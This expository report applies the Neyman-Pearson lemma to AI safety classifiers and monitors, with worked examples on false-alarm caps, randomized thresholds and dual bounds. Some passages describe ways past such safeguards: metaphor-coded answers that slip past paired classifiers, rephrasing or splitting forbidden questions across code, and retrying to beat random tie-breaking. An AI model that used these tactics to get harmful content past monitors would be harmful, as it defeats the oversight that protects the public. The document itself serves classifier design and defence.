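# Neyman-Pearson tests for flagging harmful AI outputs under a cap on false alarms, and where the likelihood-ratio threshold fails

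## The flagging decision and its two kinds of error

The Neyman-Pearson lemma is a statistical theorem about deciding which of two sources an observation came from. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published it in 1933. It gives the rule that catches the largest share of one source's observations while wrongly flagging no more than a fixed share of the other's. Radar engineers use it to decide when an echo should trigger an alarm.

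AI companies face the same kind of decision. They run safety classifiers, which are programs (often smaller AI models) that check what passes between a user and the main model and flag whatever looks dangerous, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or working code for a cyberattack. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless. Companies want to catch as much of the harmful traffic as they can while disturbing few ordinary users. The lemma describes the best they could do, under conditions that real traffic does not always meet.

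### What a classifier reads and what a flag does

Some classifiers read only the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studies monitors of this kind for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Others read the output as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an older Anthropic system with one classifier for the prompt and a separate one for the output, and explains how attackers got around the pair. One trick was to have the model answer in metaphors. A text about joining the sun's fire to the sea's gift looks innocent on its own, but in the prompt's riddle the two phrases stand for hydrogen and salt, and the product is hydrochloric acid. The replacement system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the output against it in small batches while the model is still writing.

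On Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. Another design, the probe, is a small classifier that computes a score from the monitored model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes while processing text. Most of these designs produce a score, and the system flags when the score exceeds a threshold.

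The consequences of a flag vary. On the Opus models, a flagged cybersecurity request normally goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. If the user has switched this rerouting off, the conversation pauses. A flagged attempt to extract the model's private reasoning gets no answer. In the two-stage systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier uses little compute, and its flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier that uses more. The user notices nothing unless the second classifier also flags the exchange. Other systems pass flagged cases to human reviewers. Because these consequences differ greatly in severity, a rate of mistaken flags that is harmless at a first stage could be intolerable at the stage that refuses.

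### Two distributions and two rates

The classifier can go wrong by flagging something harmless (a false alarm) or by letting something harmful pass (a miss). To state this exactly, write x for whatever the classifier reads. The word "output" will serve as its name, even where the classifier reads a prompt or a whole exchange. Let P(x) be the probability that x occurs among harmless cases, and Q(x) the probability that it occurs among harmful ones. P is the benign distribution and Q the harmful distribution. A test φ assigns each output a number φ(x) between 0 and 1, the probability of flagging it. Most deployed tests use only 0 and 1, but the theory also needs the values in between, which amount to tossing a weighted coin. Adding up over all possible outputs gives two rates:

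- false-alarm rate: a = Σ P(x) φ(x), the share of benign outputs that the test flags;
- detection rate: d = Σ Q(x) φ(x), the share of harmful outputs that the test flags.

The miss rate is 1 − d. Statisticians call a the type I error rate and d the power, while machine-learning researchers call a the false positive rate and d the recall or true positive rate. The cap α is the highest false-alarm rate the operator allows. The prevalence π is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Neither a nor d depends on π, because each is a rate within one class of outputs.

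Someone has to decide which cases belong to which class, and the choice is not always obvious. Suppose a user makes a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors flagged a large share of such users. Such a flag counts as a detection if we label cases by the request, which was harmful, but as a false alarm if we label them by the outcome, which would have been benign.

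### Rare harm and the count of mistakes

Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Both rates look excellent. In ten million exchanges the classifier would produce roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
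| Total | 5,090 | 9,994,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 flags are correct, or about 1.8%. The share of correct flags, or precision, is πd / (πd + (1 − π)a). Even perfect detection would raise it only to about 2%, with 100 correct flags out of 5,100. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.05% to about 0.0009%, which is about 55 times lower.

The classifier is still informative. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by d/a, which is 1,800, and raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 57. Whether that is high enough depends on what the flag triggers. It may well justify a second, more careful check, but it would be a poor basis for banning an account. A human reviewer would have to read about 57 flagged conversations, on average, to find a harmful one.

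The prevalence of 1 in 100,000 is an illustration, and the true figure depends on how widely one defines harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, uses a prevalence of 8% for malicious user queries, and even at that rate only 44% of the flags in its worked example are correct. A monitor with 90% detection and 10% false alarms would give that number. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which used language models to look for hidden manipulative intentions in other models' outputs, the precision of GPT-4.1 as a judge collapsed once prevalence fell to 5%. Almost any classifier can therefore look trustworthy on a test set that is half harmful.

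Rarity also rules out the most natural goal, making as few mistakes as possible. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) writes the total error as the sum of the two error rates, weighted by how common each class is: (1 − π)a + π(1 − d). The classifier in the table makes 5,010 mistakes, while a rule that never flags anything makes 100. In Tong's medical example, 1 tumour in 1,000 is malignant, and a detector misses half of the malignant tumours and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. Its total error is only about 1%, but a detector that called every tumour benign would have a total error of 0.1%.

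### Prices or a cap

One fix is to keep the sum and change the weights. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds this way, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on "hard negatives", harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that a wrong flag on an ordinary prompt is much worse than one on a prompt that looks like an attack.

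The weights are hard to choose. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after finding extremely high miss rates. With a weight of 1, the probe design they favoured had a false-alarm rate of 0.21% on ordinary short prompts and a miss rate of 69.61% on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. With a weight of 5, the rates were 0.7% and 42.46%. In effect, they judged the weights by the resulting error rates, which suggests that people have opinions about the rates rather than the weights.

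Scott (2005) makes a similar argument in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* for capping one error rate and minimising the other. In applications such as disease diagnosis and network intrusion detection, Scott argues, people find it more natural to set a tolerable false-alarm rate than to assign a weight to each kind of error. Setting a cap also doesn't require knowing how common harmful outputs are, which is useful when the training data contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does.

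Kramár and colleagues sometimes measured results with hard cutoffs on false alarms, but found them too confusing because a tiny change in a classifier could move it across the cutoff. Scott concedes that many practitioners would accept a slight breach of the cap if it meant far fewer misses. He proposes scoring a classifier by its miss rate plus a penalty of (a − α)/α whenever its false-alarm rate, a, exceeds the cap, α. Under a cap of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.11% is then penalized as heavily as ten percentage points of misses.

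### Which error to cap

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, treated a test as a rule of behaviour that controls how often errors occur in the long run, without showing whether any particular verdict is right. They compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, said that the consequences would determine which was more serious, and left the balance to the investigator. The usual practice since has been to cap whichever error seems worse. Tong therefore caps missed tumours, because a miss can be fatal, while a false alarm leads to some unnecessary treatment.

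By that reasoning, an AI company should cap misses, at least where the harm could be catastrophic. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model might help someone build a biological weapon, and that the company judged this possibility worse than frustrating many biologists. For cybersecurity, it added what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that the classifier flags on purpose so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

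Engineers often fix the false-alarm rate in advance. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their refusing classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limit depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) points out that too many trigger needless interventions and overwhelm the humans who oversee the system. Users also object. Fortune (2026) reported sharp pushback against Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work, along with a warning from Anthropic that false positives might rise while it refined its classifiers.

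A cap on false alarms is also easier to check than a cap on misses. Harmless traffic is plentiful, and when harm is rare the share of all traffic flagged is almost the same as the false-alarm rate (0.0509% against 0.05% in the table above), so a company can check the cap without labelling much traffic. Examples of serious misuse are scarce, and the reliability of any guarantee about the miss rate depends on the collection of attacks used to estimate it.

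The best rule has the same form whichever error is capped. Suppose a company decides to let through at most a share β of harmful outputs, and wants as few false alarms as possible. The probability of letting x pass is ψ(x) = 1 − φ(x), so the company must maximize Σ P(x) ψ(x) while keeping Σ Q(x) ψ(x) at or below β. This is the original problem with P and Q exchanged, and with "pass" in place of "flag". The next section proves that the best rule for the original problem is to flag when the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is high. The best rule here is therefore to pass when P(x)/Q(x) is high, which again means flagging when Q(x)/P(x) is high.

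Each test can be plotted as a point, with its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and its detection rate on the vertical axis. Gradually lowering a classifier's threshold moves its point from the bottom left corner, where it flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The points along the way form the classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Flagging by coin toss, regardless of the output, gives a point on the diagonal between those corners.

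Choosing randomly between two thresholds can also fill gaps in an ROC curve, as Scott notes. If one threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 0.02% with 70% detection, and the next gives 0.10% with 94%, then using the second on a random 37.5% of outputs and the first on the rest gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.05% with 79% detection.

The best attainable pairs, over all possible tests, form the upper edge of the region of points. A cap on false alarms selects the highest point on or to the left of a vertical line, and a cap on misses selects the leftmost point on or above a horizontal one. Let d be the highest detection rate possible under a false-alarm cap α, with d below 1. A cap of 1 − d on misses then selects the same point, because no test can reach d with a false-alarm rate below α. If one did, the company could run that test and also flag a random share w of all outputs regardless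 of the result, choosing w to bring the false-alarm rate up to α. Detection would then rise to d + w(1 − d), which is more than the highest rate possible under the cap.

A company can therefore start by choosing a target rate for either error, then adjust the threshold to reach that point on the same curve. Getting above the curve requires a better classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on more carefully drawn rules and cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in its tests, after checking that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

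### Three conditions

The lemma guarantees a best rule when whoever sets the threshold knows P(x) and Q(x) for every output, but nobody knows these for human conversation. Tong observes that a classifier built from data cannot compute the optimal test, because the test requires the two distributions themselves. Developers instead train a classifier on examples and use its score in place of the likelihood ratio.

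P and Q must also stay the same between setting the threshold and running the test. They can change as users bring new kinds of work to a model and prompts grow longer. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

The last condition is that nobody chooses harmful outputs in response to the test. This condition holds for one of the examples Neyman and Pearson discussed, testing whether stars that appear close together form a real group or lie there by chance, because the stars' positions don't depend on the test. It fails for AI outputs because people who want a model's help with an attack adapt to escape detection. They rephrase, split a forbidden question into fragments scattered through a computer program, and try again when a flag stops them.

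## The optimal rule when both distributions are known

Suppose an operator knows P and Q exactly, and neither changes once the test is running. Flagging an output x uses up P(x) of the false-alarm cap and adds Q(x) to the detection rate. TU Berlin's teaching page *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* compares choosing what to flag to shopping on a fixed budget, where P(x) is an item's price and Q(x) is its value. The best plan is to buy items in decreasing order of value per unit of price until the money runs out. For the operator, this means flagging outputs in decreasing order of the likelihood ratio, Q(x)/P(x), until the cap is reached.

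If a test flags outputs in descending order of likelihood ratio, always flagging the next output may push the false-alarm rate above the cap. A randomised test can instead flag that output with a probability between 0 and 1, chosen so that the rate just reaches the cap.

### A judge with four grades

Suppose an AI judge grades each output from 1 (looks harmless) to 4 (looks dangerous), and the flagging rule sees only the grade. Real filters can be this coarse. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a score between 0 and 1, rounded to one decimal place and then sorted into four levels, from NEGLIGIBLE to HIGH. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a developer can choose to block everything at or above a given level. The probabilities here are only an illustration:

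| Grade | Benign probability P | Harmful probability Q | Likelihood ratio Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 80 |

Suppose the cap is 1%. Grade 4 has the highest ratio, so the operator flags all of it, which catches 40% of harmful outputs and flags 0.5% of benign ones. Grade 3 has the next highest ratio, but flagging all of it would flag another 1.5% of benign outputs, and the cap allows only 0.5% more. The operator therefore flags each grade 3 output with probability one third, which reaches the cap exactly and raises the detection rate to 50%.

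Without the coin, the operator has to stop at grade 4, which gives 40% detection. Flagging all of grade 3 as well would raise detection to 70%, but the false-alarm rate would be 2%, twice the cap.

### The lemma

Write L(x) for the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), counting it as infinite when P(x) is zero. Write P(L > z) for the share of benign outputs whose ratio exceeds z. For a cap α strictly between 0 and 1, define

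- the threshold: t = the smallest z ≥ 0 for which P(L > z) ≤ α;
- the coin probability: γ = (α − P(L > t)) / P(L = t).

The optimal test φ* then flags x

- with probability 1 if Q(x) > tP(x),
- with probability γ if Q(x) = tP(x),
- with probability 0 if Q(x) < tP(x).

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma for randomised tests, no test with a false-alarm rate of at most α has a higher detection rate than φ*.

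The threshold is a quantile of the likelihood ratio among benign outputs. Flagging only outputs strictly above it keeps the false-alarm rate within the cap, and also flagging all those exactly at it brings the rate to the cap or above, so γ always lies between 0 and 1. If no benign output lies exactly at the threshold, the formula for γ divides by zero, but then the coin doesn't affect the false-alarm rate and γ can be 0. *Testing composite hypotheses via convex duality* (Rudloff and Karatzas, 2010) gives the threshold in this form and describes the rule's shape as a randomised 0-1 structure. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for γ in the setting of data privacy, where the test is an attacker's guess about whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

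For the four-grade judge, P(L > z) is 0.5% when z is at least 20 but below 80, and 2% when z is just below 20. The smallest z that satisfies a 1% cap is therefore 20, and γ = (0.01 − 0.005)/0.015 = 1/3, as before.

The rule depends only on how the ratio ranks outputs, so any score that ranks them in the same order works equally well once the threshold is converted. Kulynych and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio. The probability that an output is harmful, given its content, would also work, because it rises with the ratio at any fixed prevalence. This is why a trained classifier's score can stand in for the ratio, though learning the order from examples introduces errors, which a later section covers.

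### Why no allowed test does better

Take any other test φ, with false-alarm rate a ≤ α and detection rate d, and let d* be the detection rate of φ*. For each output, consider the product

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (Q(x) − tP(x)).

It is never negative. Where Q(x) > tP(x), φ* is 1, so neither factor is negative. Where Q(x) < tP(x), φ* is 0, so neither factor is positive. At a tie the second factor is zero. Now add up the products over all outputs. Since φ* has a false-alarm rate of exactly α, the sum is

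(d* − d) − t(α − a) ≥ 0,

so d* ≥ d + t(α − a) ≥ d. That is the whole proof.

Neyman and Pearson used a slightly different argument in 1933. They compared the likelihood-ratio region with another region that has the same probability under the benign distribution, in this report's terms. Removing the overlap leaves two parts that also have equal benign probability. Points in the part left from the likelihood-ratio region have ratios at or above the threshold, while points in the other part have ratios below it. Replacing the first part with the second therefore cannot raise the probability of detecting a harmful output.

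Neyman and Pearson did not use randomized tests. They noted that observations might be discrete or continuous, called the two cases "quite analogous" for the general argument, and worked only with the continuous one. The analogy fails in one respect, because a discrete problem may have no region with a benign probability of exactly α. For the four-grade judge, no set of grades has a total benign probability of exactly 1%.

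The proof also shows when the optimal rule is unique. Another test can match d* only if every one of the products is zero, so it must agree with φ* on every output that is not a tie (ignoring outputs that never occur). If t is above zero, the test must also use the whole cap, but it can flag ties in any way that uses exactly what remains of the cap, because each unit of false alarms there adds the same amount of detection. If t is zero, φ* already catches every harmful output, and the operator can leave the rest of the cap unused.

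### The price of a false alarm

The same algebra gives an upper bound on detection that requires no candidate rule. Pick any number t ≥ 0 and treat it as the price of false alarms. Write (z)⁺ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For every test with false-alarm rate a ≤ α,

d = Σ φ(x)(Q(x) − tP(x)) + ta ≤ Σ (Q(x) − tP(x))⁺ + tα.

The inequality holds because φ(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when φ picks out exactly the positive terms. Call the right-hand side D(t). Each price gives a valid bound, and the dual problem is to find the price that makes the bound as low as possible. For the four-grade judge with a 1% cap:

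| Price t | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound D(t) | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At t = 20, grades 1 and 2 have negative terms and grade 3 contributes exactly zero. Grade 4 contributes 0.40 − 20 × 0.005 = 0.30 and the cap contributes 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. The total is 0.50, so no test within the cap can detect more than 50% of harmful outputs. The rule with the coin detects exactly 50%, so a reader can confirm that it is optimal by checking this one sum, without comparing it with any other rule.

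The multiplier t that minimizes the bound D(t) equals the threshold. As t rises, D(t) changes at the rate α − P(L > t). Just below 20, outputs with a ratio above t make up 2% of benign traffic, which is over the cap, so raising t lowers the bound. Just above 20, they make up 0.5%, which is under the cap, so raising t raises the bound. The minimum is therefore at 20, where the rate changes sign, and the lemma defines the threshold as this same point. Rudloff and Karatzas show that a test meets the bound if and only if it has the 0-1 structure and uses the full cap. They prove this for families of distributions, so the method extends to several benign populations, each with its own multiplier.

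Around a 1% cap, raising the cap by 0.1 percentage points would raise detection by 2 points. Above a 2% cap, detection rises by 2.5 points for each point added to the cap, so the same 0.1-point increase would add only 0.25 points.

A cap therefore implies a judgement about how bad a missed harmful output is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody has stated one. Suppose again that 1 output in 100,000 is harmful. Grade 3 would then contain about 5,000 harmless outputs for every harmful one (99,999 divided by 20). Flagging any of them makes sense only if missing one harmful output is at least as bad as 5,000 false alarms. An operator who thinks it is less bad than that should lower the cap to 0.5%.

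### How the coin fills in the ROC curve

Without a coin, the threshold rules for this judge give only five points on the ROC plot:

| Grades flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 3 and 4 | 2% | 70% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 10% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Without the coin, the detection rate stays at 40% as the cap rises from 0.5% and jumps to 70% when the cap reaches 2%, so the curve is a staircase. The coin replaces each step with a sloping line, and gives the same detection and false-alarm rates as choosing at random between the thresholds at the two ends of the step. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, use this kind of mixing to show that the attainable pairs of error rates form a convex region, meaning that every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable.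 They also show that the corners of the region can always be reached without a coin.

The slopes of the line segments are the four likelihood ratios, 80, 20, 2.5 and 0.11, which decrease because the rule takes the highest ratios first. A dent in a classifier's measured ROC curve therefore shows that the operator can detect more at the same false-alarm rate by mixing the thresholds on either side of the dent, as TU Berlin points out. The dual bounds are straight lines on the same plot. Each value of the dual variable gives a line that no test can rise above, and Mullhaupt and Peng show that together these lines trace out the optimal curve.

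Ruling out randomization can lower detection, and it can also mean that the best rule is no longer a likelihood-ratio threshold. Suppose three possible outputs have benign probabilities of 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.5%, and harmful probabilities of 30%, 21% and 20%, while every other output has a much lower likelihood ratio. Under a 1% cap on false alarms, a threshold rule without randomization can flag only the first output, which has the highest ratio, and detects 30% of harmful outputs. Flagging the other two uses the cap exactly and detects 41%. With randomization, the best rule again follows the order of the ratios. It always flags the first output and flags the second 80% of the time, which detects 46.8%.

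The proof shows that removing the coin flip lowers a threshold rule's detection rate by t(α − a), the threshold t times the unused part of the cap. In the four-grade example, the loss is 20 × 0.5%, or 10 percentage points. If the likelihood ratio varies continuously, so that no single value has positive probability, the threshold rule can use the whole cap without a coin flip and loses nothing.

It matters again when an AI model is the judge, because models asked for a probability tend to give round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had three models score about 40,000 emails for signs of phishing or spam. BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, produced 1,176 different scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, general-purpose models that they only prompted, produced 11 and 10.

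The team set thresholds for a 1% cap using 2,000 legitimate emails, then measured the results on other emails. GPT-4o's best threshold under the cap detected only 56.4% of the bad emails, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The next looser threshold detected 88.7%, but its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, above the cap. Breaking ties at random brought detection to 80.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% (the team attributes the slight excess to chance in the test sample). This roughly matches the theory, which predicts about 79% detection at that false-alarm rate, based on a straight line between the results for the two thresholds.

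The coin helped the other two models much less. Claude Sonnet 4's best allowed threshold already had a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, so little of the cap was unused, and detection rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%. For BERT, the coin changed nothing. The experiment shows how much coarse grades can reduce detection, but it doesn't test the lemma itself because these scores are not true likelihood ratios.

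### Objections to the coin

Suppose two researchers ask the same question and get the same answer, which the judge grades 3. The system blocks one copy of the answer and lets the other through, and the company can give no reason for the difference. In the GPT-4o experiment, 17.2% of decisions depended on the random draw, and runs with different random seeds disagreed on 7.0% of emails. Bista and colleagues decided against the random draw because they wanted the same email to get the same treatment every time.

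Tossing a coin also gives people a reason to try again. With γ at one third, a grade 3 output passes two times out of three, so someone who can make three independent attempts has about a 96% chance of getting it through at least once. The operator could prevent this for exact copies by computing the "random" number from the text itself, so that the same text always gets the same result, but a small change of wording would still produce a new toss.

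But the operator has to divide the tie set somehow to get the extra detection, and under the lemma any division with the same false-alarm rate is equally good. Suppose a third of grade 3 outputs were in French, among harmless and harmful cases alike. Flagging every French one and none of the others would give the same 1% and 50% as the coin, but it would be much less fair, because the coin gives everyone in the tie set the same chance of a flag. How objectionable the coin is probably depends on what the flag does. Random selection for an extra check is familiar from customs and tax audits, while a random refusal is harder to defend.

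The simplest way to avoid the coin flip is to round down and accept a lower false-alarm rate. TU Berlin reports that engineers usually settle for the nearest achievable rate instead of randomizing. Rounding down reduces detection from 50% to 40% in the four-grade example, and it reduced detection from 80.0% to 56.4% for GPT-4o. An operator might also ask why the cap is exactly 1%, since the coin flip is needed only because the cap is a hard limit that falls between two achievable rates. If the operator instead gave false alarms a fixed weight relative to missed detections, flagging or passing a tied output would be equally good, and no coin flip would be needed.

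A better reply, where it is possible, is to make the score finer. Suppose a more careful judge could split grade 3 in two:

| Grade | P | Q | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, more suspicious | 0.005 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 3, less suspicious | 0.010 | 0.10 | 10 |

Flagging grade 4 and the more suspicious half of grade 3 now gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% and detects 60% of harmful outputs, without a coin flip. This beats the old optimum of 50% because the rule uses new information. The lemma guarantees optimality only among rules that use the same information, and outputs with the same grade can have quite different likelihood ratios once their text is taken into account.

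Bista and colleagues got a finer score by running GPT-4o three times with some randomness in its answers and averaging the results. A single such run gave 33 different scores and a detection rate of 28.5%, while the average of three gave 105 scores and a detection rate of 73.2% at almost the same false-alarm rate, about 0.5%. Choosing randomly between GPT-4o's two original thresholds would have given a detection rate of roughly 66% at that false-alarm rate, so averaging seems to have added information as well as breaking ties. It also triples the cost of running the judge.

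The operator can also send the tied outputs, those with grade 3, to a stronger classifier or a person. Suppose this second check flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.5% + 0.15% = 0.65%, and detection is 40% + 27% = 67%. Any check that does better than chance on the tied outputs will improve on a coin flip, which flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, but the operator has to weigh the gain against the cost and delay.

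Ties can still occur when a rule can leave some cases undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies such rules. Its proofs still assign probabilities to the possible actions when a score falls exactly on a boundary, because ties can also occur at the boundary between a verdict and no verdict.

### A ceiling on detection

The dual bound at a price of 1 is useful enough to have its own form. The sum Σ (Q(x) − P(x))⁺ is the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Setting t = 1 in D(t) gives

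d ≤ α + TV.

Mullhaupt and Peng state the same result as a lower bound of 1 − TV on the sum of the two error rates.

For the four-grade judge, TV is 0.12 + 0.285 + 0.395 = 0.80. At a cap of 10%, the ceiling is 90%, and flagging grades 2 to 4 reaches it. At a cap of 1%, the ceiling is 81%, but the best rule detects only 50%. TV is the largest gap between the detection and false-alarm rates anywhere on the curve, and the gap may be much smaller at a strict cap.

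Under a strict cap, detection rates can differ widely even when TV is the same. Suppose in one case that 80% of harmful outputs are unmistakable and the other 20% look exactly like benign ones. In another, every harmful output looks like one particular fifth of benign traffic. TV is 0.80 in both, but at a 1% cap the best detection rate is about 80% in the first case and 5% in the second. Kulynych and colleagues found similarly that tuning a data privacy system to limit an attacker's largest gap between detection and false-alarm rates could leave it more exposed to attacks with few false alarms.

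For strict caps, another value of t often gives a tighter ceiling. If no output has a likelihood ratio above M, setting t = M makes all the positive parts zero, so d ≤ Mα. With M = 50 and a false-alarm cap of 0.1%, for example, no rule can detect more than 5% of harmful outputs.

### The same words from different users

Dual-use text, such as an explanation of how a virus spreads between hosts, may help one reader design a vaccine and another plan an attack. If the same words come up with the same probabilities in legitimate and harmful cases, and the classifier's only input is the words, then P and Q are identical, TV is 0, and the ceiling becomes d ≤ α, so no classifier, however large or well trained, could beat flagging at random.

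Figures computed over all traffic can hide this. Suppose 40% of harmful outputs are explicit and never occur among benign ones. The other 60% are dual-use text, which also makes up 2% of benign traffic, with the same mix of words in both. TV over all traffic is 0.98, so the detection ceiling at a 1% cap is 99%. But any rule that reads only the words must flag the same share of harmful and harmless dual-use text. The best such rule at a 1% cap flags everything explicit and half of the dual-use text, which detects 70% of harmful outputs. At a 0.1% cap, it can flag only 5% of the dual-use text, and detection falls to 43%.

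The false alarms also fall on very few people. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 1% across all benign traffic means that the rule flags half of the legitimate dual-use outputs and no other benign ones. Catching 90% of the harmful dual-use text would mean flagging 90% of the legitimate dual-use text too. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions at Fable 5's launch resembles this choice. The later retraining succeeded, which suggests that much of the blocked text was not dual-use in this strict sense and that its wording carried information the first classifier had missed.

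Where the words are the same, only other information can help. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the lemma to guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Ray proves that no combination of judges can beat the optimal curve for the information they share. Adding information never lowers that curve, because a rule can always ignore the extra information.

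Ray also tested judges on 123 tasks, each in two versions with the same proposed action and the same instruction text. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and in the other it came from a tool's output, such as a web page or an email, which had no such authority. Ray measured how often a judge gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score, counting ties as half. A judge that sees only the action must score 0.5. Showing judges where the instruction came from makes a higher score possible, but only the largest of the three models tested benefited much. It had 7 billion parameters and scored 0.967. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.561, because it gave both versions the same risk score in 108 of the 123 pairs, and a model with half a billion tied on every pair and so scored 0.5.

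The labels in these pairs followed from a fixed policy about who may give orders, and the system knew the source of each instruction. A chatbot usually has no record of what a user intends. It may have the user's account, such as a stated profession, but this helps only to the extent that people with harmful aims make the same statement less often than everyone else.

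## The optimal rule for several user groups and several kinds of harm

Harmless users ask for different things. Security staff who test their employer's systems request scripts that most people never need, and a cap on the overall false-alarm rate does little to protect them. If they account for 5% of benign traffic, a classifier could flag a fifth of their traffic and nobody else's, and the overall rate would be only 1%. Harmful requests also vary, and a request for malware looks very different from one for a nerve agent. An operator may not know how often to expect each kind.

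The composite problem replaces the single benign distribution and the single harmful one with two families. Write P₁, …, P_K for the benign distributions of K groups. A test φ is allowed if

Σ P_i(x) φ(x) ≤ α for every group i.

The detection rate now depends on which harmful distribution Q occurs, so the operator judges a test by its lowest detection rate over the harmful family. The best test is the allowed test that makes this minimum as high as possible, which Rudloff and Karatzas call max-min optimal. The test takes only x as input, not the group label, so it must treat the same text the same way whoever wrote it.

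### Two groups with opposite rankings

A constructed example has two benign groups, one kind of harm and four forms of output. Form b might be a network-scanning script, which security staff use daily and other people almost never use. The cap on false alarms is 2% for each group.

| Form | General users P₁ | Security staff P₂ | Harmful Q | Q/P₁ | Q/P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.970 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
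| b | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 60 | 1.2 |
| c | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 80 | 10 |
| d | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 10 | 20 |

If general users were the only group, the best rule would flag all of c and b and half of d. It would detect 80% of harmful outputs but flag 29.5% of what security staff produce. The best rule for security staff alone flags all of d and a quarter of c. It detects 30% of harmful outputs, and its false-alarm rate for general users is 2.125%, slightly over their cap.

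The best allowed test flags c with probability 4/15 and d with probability 14/15, and never flags a or b. Both groups then have a false-alarm rate of exactly 2%:

- general users: 0.005 × 4/15 + 0.02 × 14/15 = 0.02;
- security staff: 0.04 × 4/15 + 0.01 × 14/15 = 0.02.

The detection rate is 0.40 × 4/15 + 0.20 × 14/15, or 29.3%.

Neither group's own likelihood ratio produces this rule. The ratio for general users ranks c far above d, while the ratio for security staff ranks d above c. The rule also does not flag b, even though b has a ratio of 60 for general users, because a quarter of security staff's harmless work takes that form.

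### A bound for every choice of weights

To show that no allowed test detects more than 29.3%, we can extend the pricing argument from the single-group case. Give each group i its own price for false alarms, a weight λ_i ≥ 0. Take any allowed test φ and any Q in the harmful family, then subtract the weighted benign probabilities and add them back:

Σ Q(x) φ(x) = Σ φ(x) [Q(x) − Σ_i λ_i P_i(x)] + Σ_i λ_i [Σ P_i(x) φ(x)].

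As with a single group, the first sum on the right is at most the total of the positive brackets. In the second, each bracket is the false-alarm rate of one group, which is at most α. Therefore

Σ Q(x) φ(x) ≤ Σ (Q(x) − Σ_i λ_i P_i(x))⁺ + α Σ_i λ_i.

We write D(Q, λ) for the right-hand side. A test's lowest detection rate cannot exceed its detection rate on Q, so D(Q, λ) also bounds the lowest rate. This inequality, called weak duality, holds for any weights λ and any Q in the family. The dual problem is to choose λ and Q to minimize the bound. With infinitely many groups, λ becomes a measure on the groups, the sums over i become integrals, and the derivation needs the Fubini–Tonelli theorem to change the order of integration.

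The bound is exact for a given test and a given Q when nothing is lost at either step. This requires two things:

- the test flags every x with Q(x) > Σ_i λ_i P_i(x) and no x with Q(x) < Σ_i λ_i P_i(x);
- every group with a positive weight has a false-alarm rate of exactly α.

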